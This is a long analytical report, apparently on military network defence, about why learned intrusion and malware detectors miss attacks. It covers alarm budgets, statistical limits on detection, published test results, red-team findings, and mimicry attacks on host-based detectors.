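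The same arithmetic makes the absence of an alert look more reassuring than it is. In the example of a million processes, over 99.9999% of those the detector does not flag are harmless, but so are 99.999% of all processes.

Axelsson expected the problem to persist because faster computers would produce more records without a matching rise in intrusions. This prediction seems to have been right. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, studied network alerts at a working security operations centre, where analysts review alerts from many sensors. According to *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026), the centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and about 0.01% of them, or roughly 2 to 13 a day, corresponded to true attacks.

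### The alarm budget

Analysts can investigate only so many alarms a day. This alarm budget determines how high the threshold must be, and therefore how many attacks the detector can catch. With a million processes and a budget of about 100 alarms, the false positive rate cannot exceed about 0.01%, a hundredth of the rate in the first example.

The table shows how that detector performs as its threshold rises, if the scores of harmless and malicious processes follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced so that a 1% false positive rate gives a 95% detection rate.

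| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Detection rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 95% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 81% | 0.8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 60% | 6% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 38% | 28% |

At 100 false alarms a day the detector misses four attacks in ten, and at ten a day it misses six in ten. Real scores rarely follow such neat curves. If some attacks score far above anything harmless, the detection rate will fall more slowly as the threshold rises, and if harmless software produces many extreme scores, it will fall faster. In either case, a detection rate of 95% measured at one threshold does not show how many attacks the same detector will catch at a threshold where analysts can handle the number of false alarms.

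The false positive rate also needs a unit, because a rate of 1% per judgment can mean a much higher rate per process if the detector judges each process repeatedly. Axelsson calls this the unit of analysis problem and avoids it by treating every ten audit records as one event.

Hiring more analysts to review more alarms helps less than it might seem, because people also get worse at spotting attacks when attacks are rare. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which one group trained on alarms that were 52% real and another on alarms that were 12% real. Both groups then judged the same kind of alarms, 32% of them real, and the group trained at 52% found more attacks and made fewer false accusations. Both training rates are far above the base rate in the operations centre. Axelsson concluded from studies of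 people who run power stations and factories that most operators would have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false.

A team can rank its alerts and work down the list until time runs out, instead of setting a fixed threshold. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen et al., 2026) tested this on eight collections of alerts from one company network and four test networks. Ranking by severity alone gave an average AUC of 0.72. Combining severity with four other clues raised the average to 0.92 and took almost no computing power. The clues were how many alerts occurred close together on the same machine or account, how many different kinds there were, how rare they were, and whether they came at irregular intervals.

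That is a large improvement, but an AUC of 0.92 still means that, on average, 8% of false alerts rank above a given true one. With 10,000 false alerts a day, that is 800 alerts. An attack that triggers several alerts is easier to find, because an analyst needs to reach only the highest-ranked one.

Hand-written rules often have no threshold to raise, so their maintainers add exclusions, which are conditions under which a rule raises no alert. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran traced nine years of changes to a large public collection of these rules. Maintainers had added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrawn them 304 times, and an estimated 87% of exclusions remained in force after three years. Each exclusion may have been sensible when someone wrote it, but nobody was responsible for removing it later. A learned detector's threshold could easily be raised in the same way and seldom lowered, since analysts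 see false alarms every day and may never learn of the attacks they miss.

### How different attacks look in the records

A detector can catch an attack only if attacks and normal activity leave different records. The size of that difference limits the detection rate that any detector reading those records can achieve at a given false positive rate.

Let N be the probability distribution of records that normal activity produces, and M the distribution that attacks produce. A detector in effect divides all possible records into those it flags, a set A, and those it does not. Its true positive rate is the probability that an attack's record falls in A, written M(A), and its false positive rate is N(A). The total variation distance between the two distributions is the largest gap that any set can achieve:

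TV = the maximum, over all sets A, of M(A) − N(A)

The detector's own set cannot do better than the maximum, so M(A) − N(A) ≤ TV. Rearranging gives

TPR ≤ FPR + TV

The bound also covers a detector that makes some decisions at random, because that detector is a mixture of several such sets, and an average of gaps cannot exceed the largest gap. Kontorovich (2024) gives this definition of the distance in *On the tensorization of the variational distance*. In *Statistical foundations of audit trail analysis for the detection of computer misuse*, Helman and Liepins (1993) proved for intrusion detection that the difference between the two distributions limits accuracy.

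If the total variation distance between the records of benign and malicious processes is 0.05 and the false positive rate has to stay at 0.1%, no rule can catch more than 5.1% of attacks. A larger network or more training data will not raise that limit, because neither changes the records.

Most detectors will not reach the ceiling. In the invented example below, each process leaves one of three records.

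| Record | Normal activity | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Opens documents only | 60% | 55% |
| Opens documents and connects to the network | 30% | 32% |
| Starts a command shell | 10% | 13% |

Flagging the last two rows gives the largest gap, 0.05, because it catches 45% of attacks and flags 40% of normal processes. But if the false positive rate cannot exceed 0.1%, a detector does best by flagging one in every 100 processes that start a shell, which catches 0.13% of attacks. This is far below the ceiling of 5.1%, which a detector could reach only if 5% of attacks left a record that normal activity never leaves.

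The distance depends on the sensor and the encoding as well as the attacks. Processing a record can reduce the distance but never increase it, a general result that Kontorovich also uses. Replacing a sequence of system calls with counts, for instance, cannot make attacks more distinguishable in principle, but it can help in practice because a detector may learn more easily from a simpler record. Helman and Liepins found that real detectors can fall far below the theoretical bound and that more training data usually helps. They also proved that choosing the best set of measurements is computationally intractable even by simple criteria, so designers must rely on rules of thumb.

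Nobody knows the true distance for a live military network, but a detector's test results give a minimum for the test data. The 2016 system-call language model caught 90% of attack traces while flagging 16% of normal ones, so the distance in that dataset was at least 0.74. Attacks on other systems can be much closer to normal activity. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) reports counts of alerts and login attempts, taken every 30 seconds on a digital twin, a working replica of a computer network. The distributions during normal operation and during intrusions mostly overlapped, although high counts were more common during intrusions. An attacker can also reduce the distance by imitating normal activity.

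### Watching for longer

One way to increase the distance is to collect more observations before deciding. Suppose that each observation has a distance of 0.05 and is independent of the others. The two distributions then overlap by 95%, so an observation from an attack has a 95% chance of being one that normal activity could equally have supplied. The chance that this is true of all 20 observations is at least 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The distance for the whole set is therefore at most

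1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

which raises the ceiling on the detection rate from about 5% to about 64%.

A detector can get near 64% if, at each observation, an attack has a 5% chance of doing something that normal activity never does, because a single occurrence then reveals the attack. Detection is much harder if attacks only change the proportions of common actions. Suppose an action makes up 47.5% of normal events and 52.5% of events in an attack. The distance for each observation is again 0.05, but a bound of Kontorovich's limits the distance after 20 observations to √20 × 0.05, or about 0.22.

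*Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the distance for many observations cannot be worked out, even approximately, from the distance for one. A designer also has to know whether the difference comes from rare giveaways or from small shifts. With rare giveaways, 59 independent observations are enough for a distance of 0.95. A general formula in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), which applies the same mathematics to detecting AI-written text, guarantees that distance only after about 3,000 observations.

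Even a total variation distance of 0.95 between benign and malicious processes may leave too many false alarms. At that distance, some rule has a true positive rate 95 percentage points above its false positive rate, but its false positive rate could be as high as 5%, or 50,000 false alarms among a million benign processes.

Real events are not independent, so these figures can be too high or too low. A program that reads a large file may make thousands of nearly identical calls, and the thousandth adds almost no information to the first. False alarms are also related. Uetz and colleagues note that a harmless misconfiguration can set off many alerts, usually of one or a few kinds, and that routine automated tasks tend to trigger alerts at regular intervals. Twenty alerts from one misconfigured backup program may provide little more evidence than one.

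Dependence between events can also help detection, because their order may reveal an attack whose individual events are all ordinary. Li and Das (2018), in *Analyzing and Improving Performance of a Class of Anomaly-based Intrusion Detectors*, analysed a simple detector that stores every short sequence of system calls seen in normal use and flags any sequence not in its store. If normal use contains only the sequence a, b, c, and an intrusion produces a, b, a, a, no single call is new, but the pairs "b, a" and "a, a" are. A detector with a window of two calls, meaning that it checks two consecutive calls at a time, therefore flags the intrusion. The detector works only if its window is at least as long as the shortest new sequence in the attack. Some intrusions contain no new sequence of any length, so this method cannot detect them.

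Waiting for more evidence also gives an intruder more time. A detector that needed a minute of evidence would have been little use against the ransomware in the Cardiff and Airbus experiments. When an intruder steals data slowly, the detector has more time to collect evidence, but the alarm cannot undo any copying that came before it.

A common compromise is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up weak evidence as it arrives and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. One version subtracts a fixed allowance from each new score and never lets the total fall below zero:

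new total = max(0, old total + score − allowance)

With an allowance of 0.5, harmless activity that scores around 0 keeps the total near zero. Activity that scores 0.7 adds 0.2 each time and reaches a threshold of 2 after ten observations. Activity with higher scores reaches the threshold sooner. Lowering the threshold also shortens the delay but causes more false alarms.

Tavakkoli, Mohsenzadegan and Kyamakya (2026), in *SwarmReconGuard*, tested a detector of this kind on a simulated web service. Up to 10,000 clients, each making only three requests, jointly mapped out what the service contained. With 10,000 clients, the detector caught 85.7% of attacks and raised no false alarms in 40 harmless runs. This shows that many weak observations can add up to a usable signal, but 40 runs are too few to establish a false positive rate as low as 0.1%. They also measured how much the attackers had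 learned by the time of the alarm, which reflects the harm from delay better than the number of seconds alone.

### Cohen's proof

The limits so far concern how many errors a detector makes. In *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984), Fred Cohen, who did the first formal work on computer viruses, proved that no detector can be free of errors.

1. Suppose there is a program D that can examine any program, always finishes, and always answers correctly whether that program is a virus. A virus here means a program that infects other programs when it runs.
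2. Someone writes a program C that contains D and uses it to examine C itself.
3. If D answers that C is a virus, C stops without infecting anything. If D answers that C is not a virus, C infects another program.
4. In the first case C is harmless, so D was wrong. In the second case C is a virus, so D was wrong again.
5. Since D gives a wrong answer about C either way, a program that is always right cannot exist.

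Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, reaches the same conclusion from the halting problem, which is the problem of deciding whether any given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can solve it. For any program P, one can build another that runs P with all its file changes diverted to a temporary copy, so that P cannot infect anything, and then infects a file once P has finished. The new program is a virus only if P eventually stops, so a perfect virus detector would also solve the halting problem. Similar arguments apply to almost any behaviour that a detector might look for.

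Cohen argued that watching what a program does cannot solve the problem either. A compiler, which translates programmers' code into a program the machine can run, meets the definition of a virus if it produces a new version of itself. Whether it does so depends on the code it receives, so recognising a harmful run in advance means judging that code, which is the original problem. Evans sees no theoretical reason why a monitor that observes and blocks actions could not be perfect. The two positions are compatible if Cohen is discussing how to predict what a program will do and Evans is discussing how to block a harmful action when the program attempts it. Evans adds that the monitor would need an exact definition of malicious behaviour, which nobody has.

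The proof rules out little that a defender needs. It shows that every detector must fail on some program, but that program may be a contrived one that no attacker would use. It also permits a detector that makes only one kind of error, such as one that flags every program and so never misses a malicious one. Evans points out that the proof assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. Checking every state of a real computer is still infeasible, however, because even 16 kilobytes of memory can be in 2¹³¹⁰⁷² states.

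Cohen still saw a use for detection. A suitable detector can find any particular virus, even though every detector can be evaded by some virus. Cohen suggested accepting some errors and reporting events that are rare in normal use once they pass a threshold, which is close to what a next-event predictor does today. For this kind of detector, the total variation bound is more useful than the undecidability proof, because only the bound limits how many attacks the detector can catch.

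### When permission decides the matter

In the same paper Cohen observed that "the services used by a virus are legitimate in legitimate uses". The point applies well beyond viruses. Suppose an administrator's account copies a personnel database to another server at two in the morning. The administrator may be carrying out an ordered migration, or an intruder may be using a stolen password. In both cases the same program makes the same system calls on the same files. The distance between the records of such actions is zero, so the bound becomes TPR ≤ FPR, and a detector can do no better than flag copies at random.

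Harmless activity often seems to look the same as hostile activity in the record. In the operations centre that Yang and colleagues studied, 49% of alerts correctly matched the activity they were meant to match, but that activity had a business reason. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran write that making a rule more precise is often impossible because the record contains nothing to distinguish the harmless case from the hostile one. Sometimes the distinction also depends on what the owner wants. Evans gives the example of a program that replaces advertisements on web pages. It could be malware or an ad blocker that the owner chose to install.

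The remedy is to add information from outside the trace. Adding a fact to the record can never reduce the total variation distance, and the right fact can increase it greatly. In an invented example, administrators make 1,000 such copies a day, one of which is a theft. Change records, in which staff register planned work and get it approved, match 98% of the authorised copies and 10% of the thefts. Flagging every copy without a matching record would catch 90% of the thefts and raise about 20 false alarms a day. Few improvements to a neural network could help as much if the distance was zero without the change records.

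Change records are probably the most practical addition, because many organisations already keep them and software can compare them with a trace. A useful record must include the machine, the account, the time and the kind of work, since an entry as vague as "database maintenance this week" would match almost any activity. The vehicle agent in Kott and colleagues' example used this sort of information to detect a configuration change outside scheduled maintenance. However, urgent repairs are often made before anyone records them, and an intruder who can read the records can wait for an approved period.

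Better evidence of identity helps with stolen passwords. An audit record usually names an account, not the person using it. A physical token, a recent check of who is at the keyboard, or a record of where a program came from would help connect the account's activity to a person. Cohen found that none of the systems examined in 1984 kept track of a program's owner when another user ran it. But proof of identity doesn't help detect malicious code running in a genuine user's session, or an attack by the genuine user.

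Orders and duty rosters could give a detector an official statement of who should be doing what, which civilian networks seldom have. For example, a burst of copying is expected from a unit with orders to move its data before a deployment, but not from a unit on leave. However, most orders are written for people, and a detector would need them in a form that software can read. Giving every endpoint a description of current operations would also create a new target for spies. It might be safer for endpoints to query a protected central service that returns only a yes or no on whether activity is expected, but this fails when the unit is cut off from the network.

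Where no such record exists, an analyst may still know the answer. An experiment described in the 2023 study of false alarms found that knowledge of the network improved decisions about alerts more than general security expertise did. An analyst can also phone the administrator and ask, which is slow, but an intruder with a stolen password does not control the administrator's answer.

Tavakkoli and colleagues list two other options for a defender who cannot tell attackers from legitimate users: disclose less to everyone, or accept some loss. On a military network, disclosing less could mean giving each account access only to the files its current work requires. This restriction limits what an intruder can take even if the detector raises no alarm. It does not stop an analyst who reads a file under orders and also memorises it for a foreign government. The analyst's identity, orders and change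 records are genuine, and the trace is the same as a loyal analyst's.

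## How many attacks learned detectors miss in tests, and why

Published tests of malware detectors give miss rates from under 1% to over 80%. The rates differ mainly because testers choose different attacks, run them in different places and count different things as a detection. In the most thorough public test with military backing, a US Navy prize challenge, most products missed about half the malware.

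### The Navy prize challenge

The Naval Information Warfare Systems Command (NAVWAR), which develops and supplies the US Navy's information systems, offered $100,000 for the best endpoint product that used machine learning to detect malware. NAVWAR (2020) announced in March 2020 that FireEye had won and Elastic had come second. The versions tested are therefore more than six and a half years old.

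The US Department of Energy's Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran the test. *AI ATAC 1* (Bridges, Weber and colleagues, 2023) reports results for eight detectors but does not name them, as the challenge required. Four were learned endpoint detectors entered for the prize, and two were signature-based endpoint products included for comparison. The seventh watched network traffic and ran suspicious files in virtual machines to see what they did. The eighth was a security vendor's algorithm for classifying files.

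The team collected 100,000 files, half of them malicious. The harmless files came from popular download sites. Most of the malware came from a public collection, but about 1,000 malicious programs were previously unknown. The mix of file types roughly matched that on VirusTotal, a website that checks submitted files with dozens of antivirus engines.

Each trial used a fresh Windows virtual machine with one detector installed. The test software delivered a file, waited about 90 seconds, ran or opened the file, and waited about 90 seconds more. An alert at any stage counted as a detection. The team ran the 800,000 trials about 2,000 at a time and finished testing each detector in about 15 hours.

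| Detector | All malware caught | Known malicious programs caught | Never-seen malicious programs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned product 1 | 45% | 81% | 45.5% |
| Learned product 2 | 47% | 88% | 40.1% |
| Learned product 3 | 51% | 60% | 38.1% |
| Learned product 4 | 46% | 71% | 27.8% |
| Signature product 1 | 49% | 68% | 3.8% |
| Signature product 2 | 65% | 77% | 4.4% |
| Network detector | 79% | 91% | 59.4% |
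| Vendor's algorithm | 60% | 94% | 59.7% |

The last column is the best evidence for learned detectors. The signature products caught about 4% of the never-seen programs, and the learned endpoint products caught roughly ten times as many. But each learned endpoint product missed more than half of these programs, and 23% of them got past all eight detectors.

The rates for all malware are lower than for known programs, largely because some products ignore many file types. Learned product 1 caught 79% of malicious programs and 32% of malicious compressed files, but no malicious PDFs, web pages, images or Office documents. About 72% of the files it missed belonged to types it never caught. Training a model better would not help a product catch files it never inspects.

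The six endpoint products raised false alarms on between about 5 and 195 of the 50,000 harmless files, and more than 99% of each product's alarms were correct. Bridges and colleagues estimate that a computer in ordinary use encounters 50,000 files a year, of which only 1.16% are malicious. With that mix, the product with the most false alarms would raise about 190 false alarms and 260 correct ones per computer each year, so only 57% would be correct. Popular downloads are also probably easier to recognise as harmless than software written for a single military system.

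In the test, the learned endpoint products typically raised an alert within a minute of a file's arrival, before it ran. Their scores therefore mostly reflect how well they recognise a malicious file and are weak evidence of how well they follow a running process. No intruder in the test stole a password, moved between machines or spent weeks copying documents, and the test excluded attacks that used only tools already on the computer.

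Some test conditions may have made the measured detection rates too low. The virtual machines had no internet connection, so products could not consult their vendors' cloud services, although this makes the test more relevant to classified networks. Bridges and colleagues did not check that the malware worked in the virtual machines, or that every file from a malicious source was malicious. A detector that correctly ignored a harmless file labelled malicious would have been marked as missing malware.

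The network detector's 79% suggests that running files before judging them helps, but the method is slow, taking a median of 4.3 minutes to raise an alert in an earlier test. It also needs unencrypted traffic and cannot immediately quarantine a file on the computer that received it.

The team ranked the products by their estimated yearly cost to an organisation, including the damage from missed malware. Signature product 2 was cheapest when each missed file could do at most $1,000 of damage. The learned products began to cost less than both signature products when 1% of malware was new and each new piece could do about $35,500 of damage. The second case seems closer to the military's situation, because a state can write new malware for a valuable target.

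An earlier Oak Ridge study, *Beyond the Hype*, tested four commercial products on 3,536 files. Precision was again nearly perfect, but the products missed 37% of the malware, including every polyglot file (one that is valid as more than one file type). As in the Navy test, learned products caught about 40% of never-seen files and the signature product about 4%. The Navy test took its never-seen programs from this study, so the similar results are weaker confirmation than they appear.

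### From sandboxes to real computers

The most informative test of detectors that judge behaviour is by Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*. They obtained about a million traces that an antivirus vendor had recorded on customers' Windows computers in more than 100 countries between January and July 2018. The traces came from about 25,000 harmless programs and 900 malicious ones, and listed actions such as creating files, changing settings and starting processes. The malicious programs had infected real computers, and the vendor's defences had not detected them at the time.

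The team also collected traces of about 150,000 programs from two commercial sandboxes. They trained three kinds of model, none of them a plain recurrent network, on programs first seen before April 2018 and tested them on later ones. The simplest model, which looks for short runs of actions largely regardless of where they occur in the trace, did best on real computers. The team counted a malicious program as detected if the model's score for one trace of it exceeded a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless programs.

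| Training traces | Test traces | Detection rate | After the team's remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Sandbox | about 95% | – |
| Sandbox | Real computers | 17% | 22% |
| Real computers | Real computers | 49% | 52% |

Even the low figures somewhat overstate how well the detectors would work in practice. The team had too few malicious programs to set some aside for choosing between versions of each model, so it chose the versions that did best on the test data. A developer with only sandbox traces could not do this. When the team chose sandbox-trained versions by their sandbox results, none of the averages on real computers exceeded about 14%. The models also read each trace to the end, by which time ransomware would have done its damage. The figures are also for a false positive rate of 1%, which is far higher than most alarm budgets allow.

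The behavioural detector received only programs that earlier defences had failed to classify, so its 49% detection rate is not the share of all attacks that a protected computer would stop. If the earlier defences stop 95% of malware and the detector catches 49% of the rest, together they stop about 97.5%. The remaining 2.5% probably include the most carefully prepared attacks.

The data is old and comes from one vendor's customers. It also includes only about 400 malicious test programs, so the improvement from 49% to 52% could be partly chance, but the gap between 95% and 17% is much too large to be explained by chance.

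### Why detection rates fall

#### Earlier filters leave the hardest cases

Antivirus products run quick checks first, such as lists of known files and signatures, and pass on only the programs that these checks cannot classify. When Kaya and colleagues changed the mix of malware families in their sandbox test to match the mix on real computers, the detection rate fell from 93% to 63%. This drop accounts for about 30 of the 44 percentage points between the sandbox result and the 49% for models trained on real computers. Malware that fitted no known family was especially hard to detect, and it made up 24% of the malicious programs on real computers but only 5% of those in the sandbox test.

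The harmless programs that reach this stage are also harder to classify. About 8% of those in the test on real computers came from Microsoft, and nearly all of these were updates to Windows' antivirus software, which change sensitive parts of the system. One model gave them an average score about two and a half times that of harmless programs in general.

This cause should apply at least as strongly to military networks, because a state can buy the same commercial products and adjust its malware until they miss it. The exception is an isolated network with outdated signatures. More malware that is easy to detect would reach the behavioural detector there and raise its detection rate, even though the network as a whole was less safe.

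#### Programs behave differently on different computers

The team measured how much pairs of traces differed on a scale from about 0 (nearly identical) to about 1 (almost nothing in common). For the ransomware WannaCry, the average was 0.16 between traces from the same sandbox, 0.44 between traces from real computers, and 0.67 between a trace from that sandbox and one from a real computer. Harmless software also varied. The launcher for the game platform Roblox sometimes downloaded updates and sometimes started a game, but it never started a game in either sandbox. A model trained on the sandbox traces would therefore have no example of the launcher starting a game, which is its most ordinary use.

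Standardised military office computers probably vary less than the vendor's customers did, so a detector trained on some of them should work better on the others. But each type of ship's control system or radio needs its own training data, and there may be few machines to collect it from. In Kaya and colleagues' experiments, each doubling of the training data from real computers added only five or six points to the detection rate, which rose from 35% with a quarter of the data to 41% with half and 46% with all of it.

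#### Models learn accidents of the sandbox

In one sandbox, traces from 3% of the programs mentioned the music service Spotify, and all of those programs were malicious. On real computers, traces from 0.2% of programs mentioned Spotify, and none of those programs were malicious. The sandbox's operators had probably installed Spotify on it. A model trained on the sandbox traces could learn to treat Spotify as a sign of malware. Researchers found more than 100 such misleading associations.

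Some malware stops when it detects a sandbox, so it leaves a very short trace. The models therefore learned that short traces are suspicious, which was true in the sandbox but not on real computers. To reduce these errors, the team trained models to represent two traces of the same program similarly, even when the traces came from different machines. This raised detection by only one or two points.

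A detector trained on a military cyber range, a replica network built for tests and exercises, may learn patterns in the scripts that imitate users, or the names of the machines from which the attacks start. Training on data from a unit's own computers avoids this problem, but that data contains few examples of attacks.

#### Some labels are wrong

Kaya and colleagues labelled a program malicious if more than five VirusTotal engines flagged it. They therefore labelled 6 of the 19 Roblox programs in the training data malicious, but none of the 29 in the test data, and the model learned to flag harmless software. The team tried "soft" labels, which give a program flagged by a few engines a value between 0 and 1 to keep the model from being overconfident in doubtful cases. This added about one point for the simplest model and nearly six for a more complex one.

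Researchers often avoid the problem by discarding disputed programs, but this makes the test easier. In the test on real computers, about 28% of the programs had been flagged by 1 to 19 engines. Without them, the detection rate would have been 67% instead of 49%.

Staff on military networks cannot upload classified software to a public website, so they would have to label it themselves. They can probably identify their own programs reliably, but they may label an undiscovered intrusion as normal activity.

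#### Attacks and normal activity change

Drift, the gradual change in attacks and normal activity after training, is separate from the sudden change between a sandbox and a real computer. Kaya and colleagues cite earlier research in which a detector's performance fell by more than 50% in two years. Their own data covers too short a period to show this, so a detector left unchanged for longer would probably catch even fewer attacks than theirs did. The Cardiff and Airbus detector also did much worse on newer malware than on its validation data.

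One response is to have the model set aside traces unlike those it learned from instead of classifying them. Kaya and colleagues tried this with a model trained on sandbox traces, adjusting it to set aside 15% of them. On real computers it set aside 68% of the malicious traces and 46% of the harmless ones. Of the malicious programs it still classified, it caught only 26%. Nearly half of all harmless programs would be too many for analysts to examine, so this method does not fix a model that was trained in a sandbox and used on real computers. It may be more useful against slow drift, when only a few traces at first differ from those the model learned from.

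Drift is likely to be a serious problem for the military. Adversaries change their tools on purpose, deployments and exercises change normal activity, and accreditation can delay retraining. A weapon's control computer may be an exception if it runs the same software for years. Its normal activity would change little, so a detector that had learned it could stay accurate much longer than one on an office network.

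### Independent tests of newer products

Industry tests usually report much higher detection rates. Bridges and colleagues cite April 2022 results from the testing company AV-Test, in which the industry average was 99.8% on never-seen files and all 20 products scored at least 5.5 out of 6. They argue that such tests are too easy to reveal differences between products. Some products may have improved since the Navy test, but the gap is too wide to attribute to improvement alone, because the two tests used different files and conditions.

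MITRE, a US nonprofit research organisation, runs evaluations that come closer to a real intrusion. Its staff carry out a sequence of actions modelled on known attackers and record how each product responds. The 2024 round covered 19 vendors and imitated North Korean malware for Apple computers and two kinds of ransomware. According to CyberScoop's *Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations put cybersecurity products through rigors*, some products had higher false positive rates than detection rates. William Booth, who managed the evaluations, described vendors with 100% detection and a false positive rate of 90%.

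Booth also said that many vendors had difficulty with the stages of an attack that follow the first break-in. Ransomware can resemble ordinary file encryption, and by then the malicious file that a product might have recognised has already run.

SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025) reports that eleven vendors took part and that several advertised detection rates of 100%. The two test scenarios imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal group, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese state-sponsored group. Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne took part in 2024 but not in 2025, so the results leave out some major products.

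MITRE counts detections by "sub-step", a single action by the attacker, and sorts them into five categories by how much an analyst can learn from them. Sophos, one of the vendors, reports that its product gave useful alerts for every sub-step in both scenarios. It distinguishes these from alerts that also identify the exact technique. A perfect score therefore means that a product noticed every action in two particular attacks, but it is not an estimate of the share of all attacks the product would catch. MITRE also designs the scenarios using public reports about attackers, which vendors can study too.

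The 2025 round of MITRE's evaluations gave more weight to precise alerts that analysts can act on, and still tested for false alarms. But Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* points out that MITRE does not say which results are better. Buyers therefore have to weigh detections against false alarms themselves. The scores also apply to whole products, which combine learned models with hand-written rules and other methods in different proportions, so even a reliable score would not show how much the learned models contributed.

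### What military red teams have found

Military red teams attack their own side's networks, with permission, to test the defenders. Their attacks are the closest thing to evidence from live networks, but they test people, procedures and many tools together. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, oversees these assessments. According to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), it assessed cyber effects during 16 military exercises that fiscal year and ran six longer campaigns in which red teams kept access to networks to imitate a patient adversary.

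In the clearest finding about detection, Navy ships reported more cyber incidents than before when red teams attacked them during pre-deployment training. A reported incident counts as a detection whether a tool or a sailor noticed it first. DOT&E attributes the increase to specialist cyber teams on board and response plans circulated before each assessment. Better detectors may have contributed, but the finding is not evidence that they did. Preparation shortly before a test may also make crews more alert than usual.

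DOT&E also observed measurable improvement in cyber defence at US Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces, particularly in combining sensor data from several networks. It gives no detection rate with either finding, so readers can't tell whether defenders went, for example, from reporting 5% of red-team actions to 10% or from 50% to 90%. Those results would leave a commander with very different risks.

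Earlier reports are more pessimistic. DOT&E wrote in its fiscal 2022 summary that years of assessments supported the assumption that adversaries had already breached the department's networks. Another summary reported that red teams were finding it harder to break in or keep their access, but estimated that defences were not improving faster than adversaries' abilities.

Success against a red team may also exaggerate how well a network would do against a hostile state. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments*, from fiscal 2019, described a widening gap between what military red teams and hostile states could do. Three years later, the office still reported that the teams lacked staff and resources. It has since worked on better tools for them, including some that use AI.

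Outside researchers may now find it harder to track these results. On July 30, 2026, the Pentagon took down the office's unclassified annual reports, citing concerns about what AI could extract from them, according to the news aggregator ThreatCluster (2026).

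## Attacks that look like ordinary activity

An attacker can evade a signature by changing the attack's code, but a detector that judges behaviour may still catch the attack because the new code has to do much the same things. The detector loses much of this advantage when the attacker uses a stolen password and the computer's own administration tools, because that behaviour is normal. An attacker can also arrange an attack so that its trace resembles normal activity. Researchers call this a mimicry attack.

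### Changed code and borrowed tools

An attacker can rewrite ransomware so that it matches no stored signature, but the program still has to open the victim's files, read them and overwrite them with encrypted versions, so a detector that monitors file activity has as much evidence as before. In the Cardiff and Airbus experiments, a random forest detected all 22 ransomware samples without examining their code.

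An intruder with a stolen password may not need to bring any programs. Operating systems include tools for running commands on other machines, listing accounts, copying files and changing settings. Administrators use these tools every day, so blocking them would stop that work. Heinzl and Nissl note that attackers who misuse these tools produce provenance graphs that closely resemble those of harmless administration. They found that neither learned detectors nor hand-written rules are robust to this by design.

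The intruder's behaviour may still differ from that of the account's owner. Someone new to a network has to find out what is on it, so they may contact hundreds of machines that the owner never uses. They may also log in from an unfamiliar computer or work at odd hours. A detector that has learned each account's habits can catch this. It is more likely to catch an intruder using a clerk's account than one using an administrator's, because an administrator's normal work is more varied and includes actions, such as changing server settings, that would be unusual for a clerk. This gives intruders a reason to want administrators' passwords, in addition to the extra permissions those accounts have.

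### State intrusions and an official test

The best-documented example is Volt Typhoon, the Chinese group that penetrated US critical infrastructure. In February 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency, the FBI and allied agencies reported in a joint advisory that the group had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. After breaking in, the group rarely used malware and relied on valid accounts and built-in tools. In some cases it may also have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours so that its login times would not trigger an alert.

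In five years, a detector could be trained and retrained several times with the intruder present. But the advisory gives no miss rate for learned detectors, and the victims' defences varied. Agencies can also only describe intrusions that someone eventually found.

A theft of government email in 2023 shows that valid access does not always hide an intruder. A group linked to China had obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge the digital tokens that prove a user has logged in, so the mail service treated the intruders as legitimate users. The US State Department discovered the theft in June because its analysts had written a rule for the log that records access to mailboxes. The log showed access by an application that did not normally read mail. CISA and the FBI wrote in an advisory the following month that they knew of no other log that would have revealed the activity. At the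 time, Microsoft provided this log only to customers who paid for a higher tier of service. The detector was a hand-written rule for a cloud service, not a learned model of processes, but it worked by finding a departure from normal behaviour. A learned model would have needed the same log.

CISA also attacks civilian networks, at their owners' request, to test their defences. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (November 2024) describes one such test, on an unnamed critical infrastructure organisation. The organisation's endpoint products detected only a few of the programs that CISA's red team installed. One product detected the program that the team had first sent by email. This counts as a true positive, but it did not help the organisation because nobody read the alert or acted on it.

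Defenders found much of the team's activity on the Linux machines only after CISA had warned them through another channel about the weakness the team had used to get in. They then removed most of the team's access over several weeks and delayed its progress towards sensitive systems. CISA concluded that the organisation had relied too heavily on endpoint products and had too few protections on the network itself. Like the military assessments, this one does not show how much of the failure was due to learned models.

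### Wagner and Soto's argument

These cases show that intruders can blend in, but they do not show when a particular detector could have caught them. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, gave an exact condition. Let P be the set of all traces that pass the detector without an alarm, and G the set of all traces that achieve the attacker's goal. An undetected attack exists exactly when

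P ∩ G ≠ ∅

which means that at least one trace belongs to both sets. Wagner and Soto assumed that the attacker knows how the detector works and roughly what it has learned as normal. They considered this realistic because popular software is hard to keep secret, and because the same program behaves similarly on similar machines.

They applied the condition to pH, a detector that learns which short sequences of system calls occur in normal use. With a window of six calls, whether pH accepts the next call depends only on the previous five. A program can therefore represent P as a map in which each point is a sequence of five recent calls and each permitted next call leads to another point.

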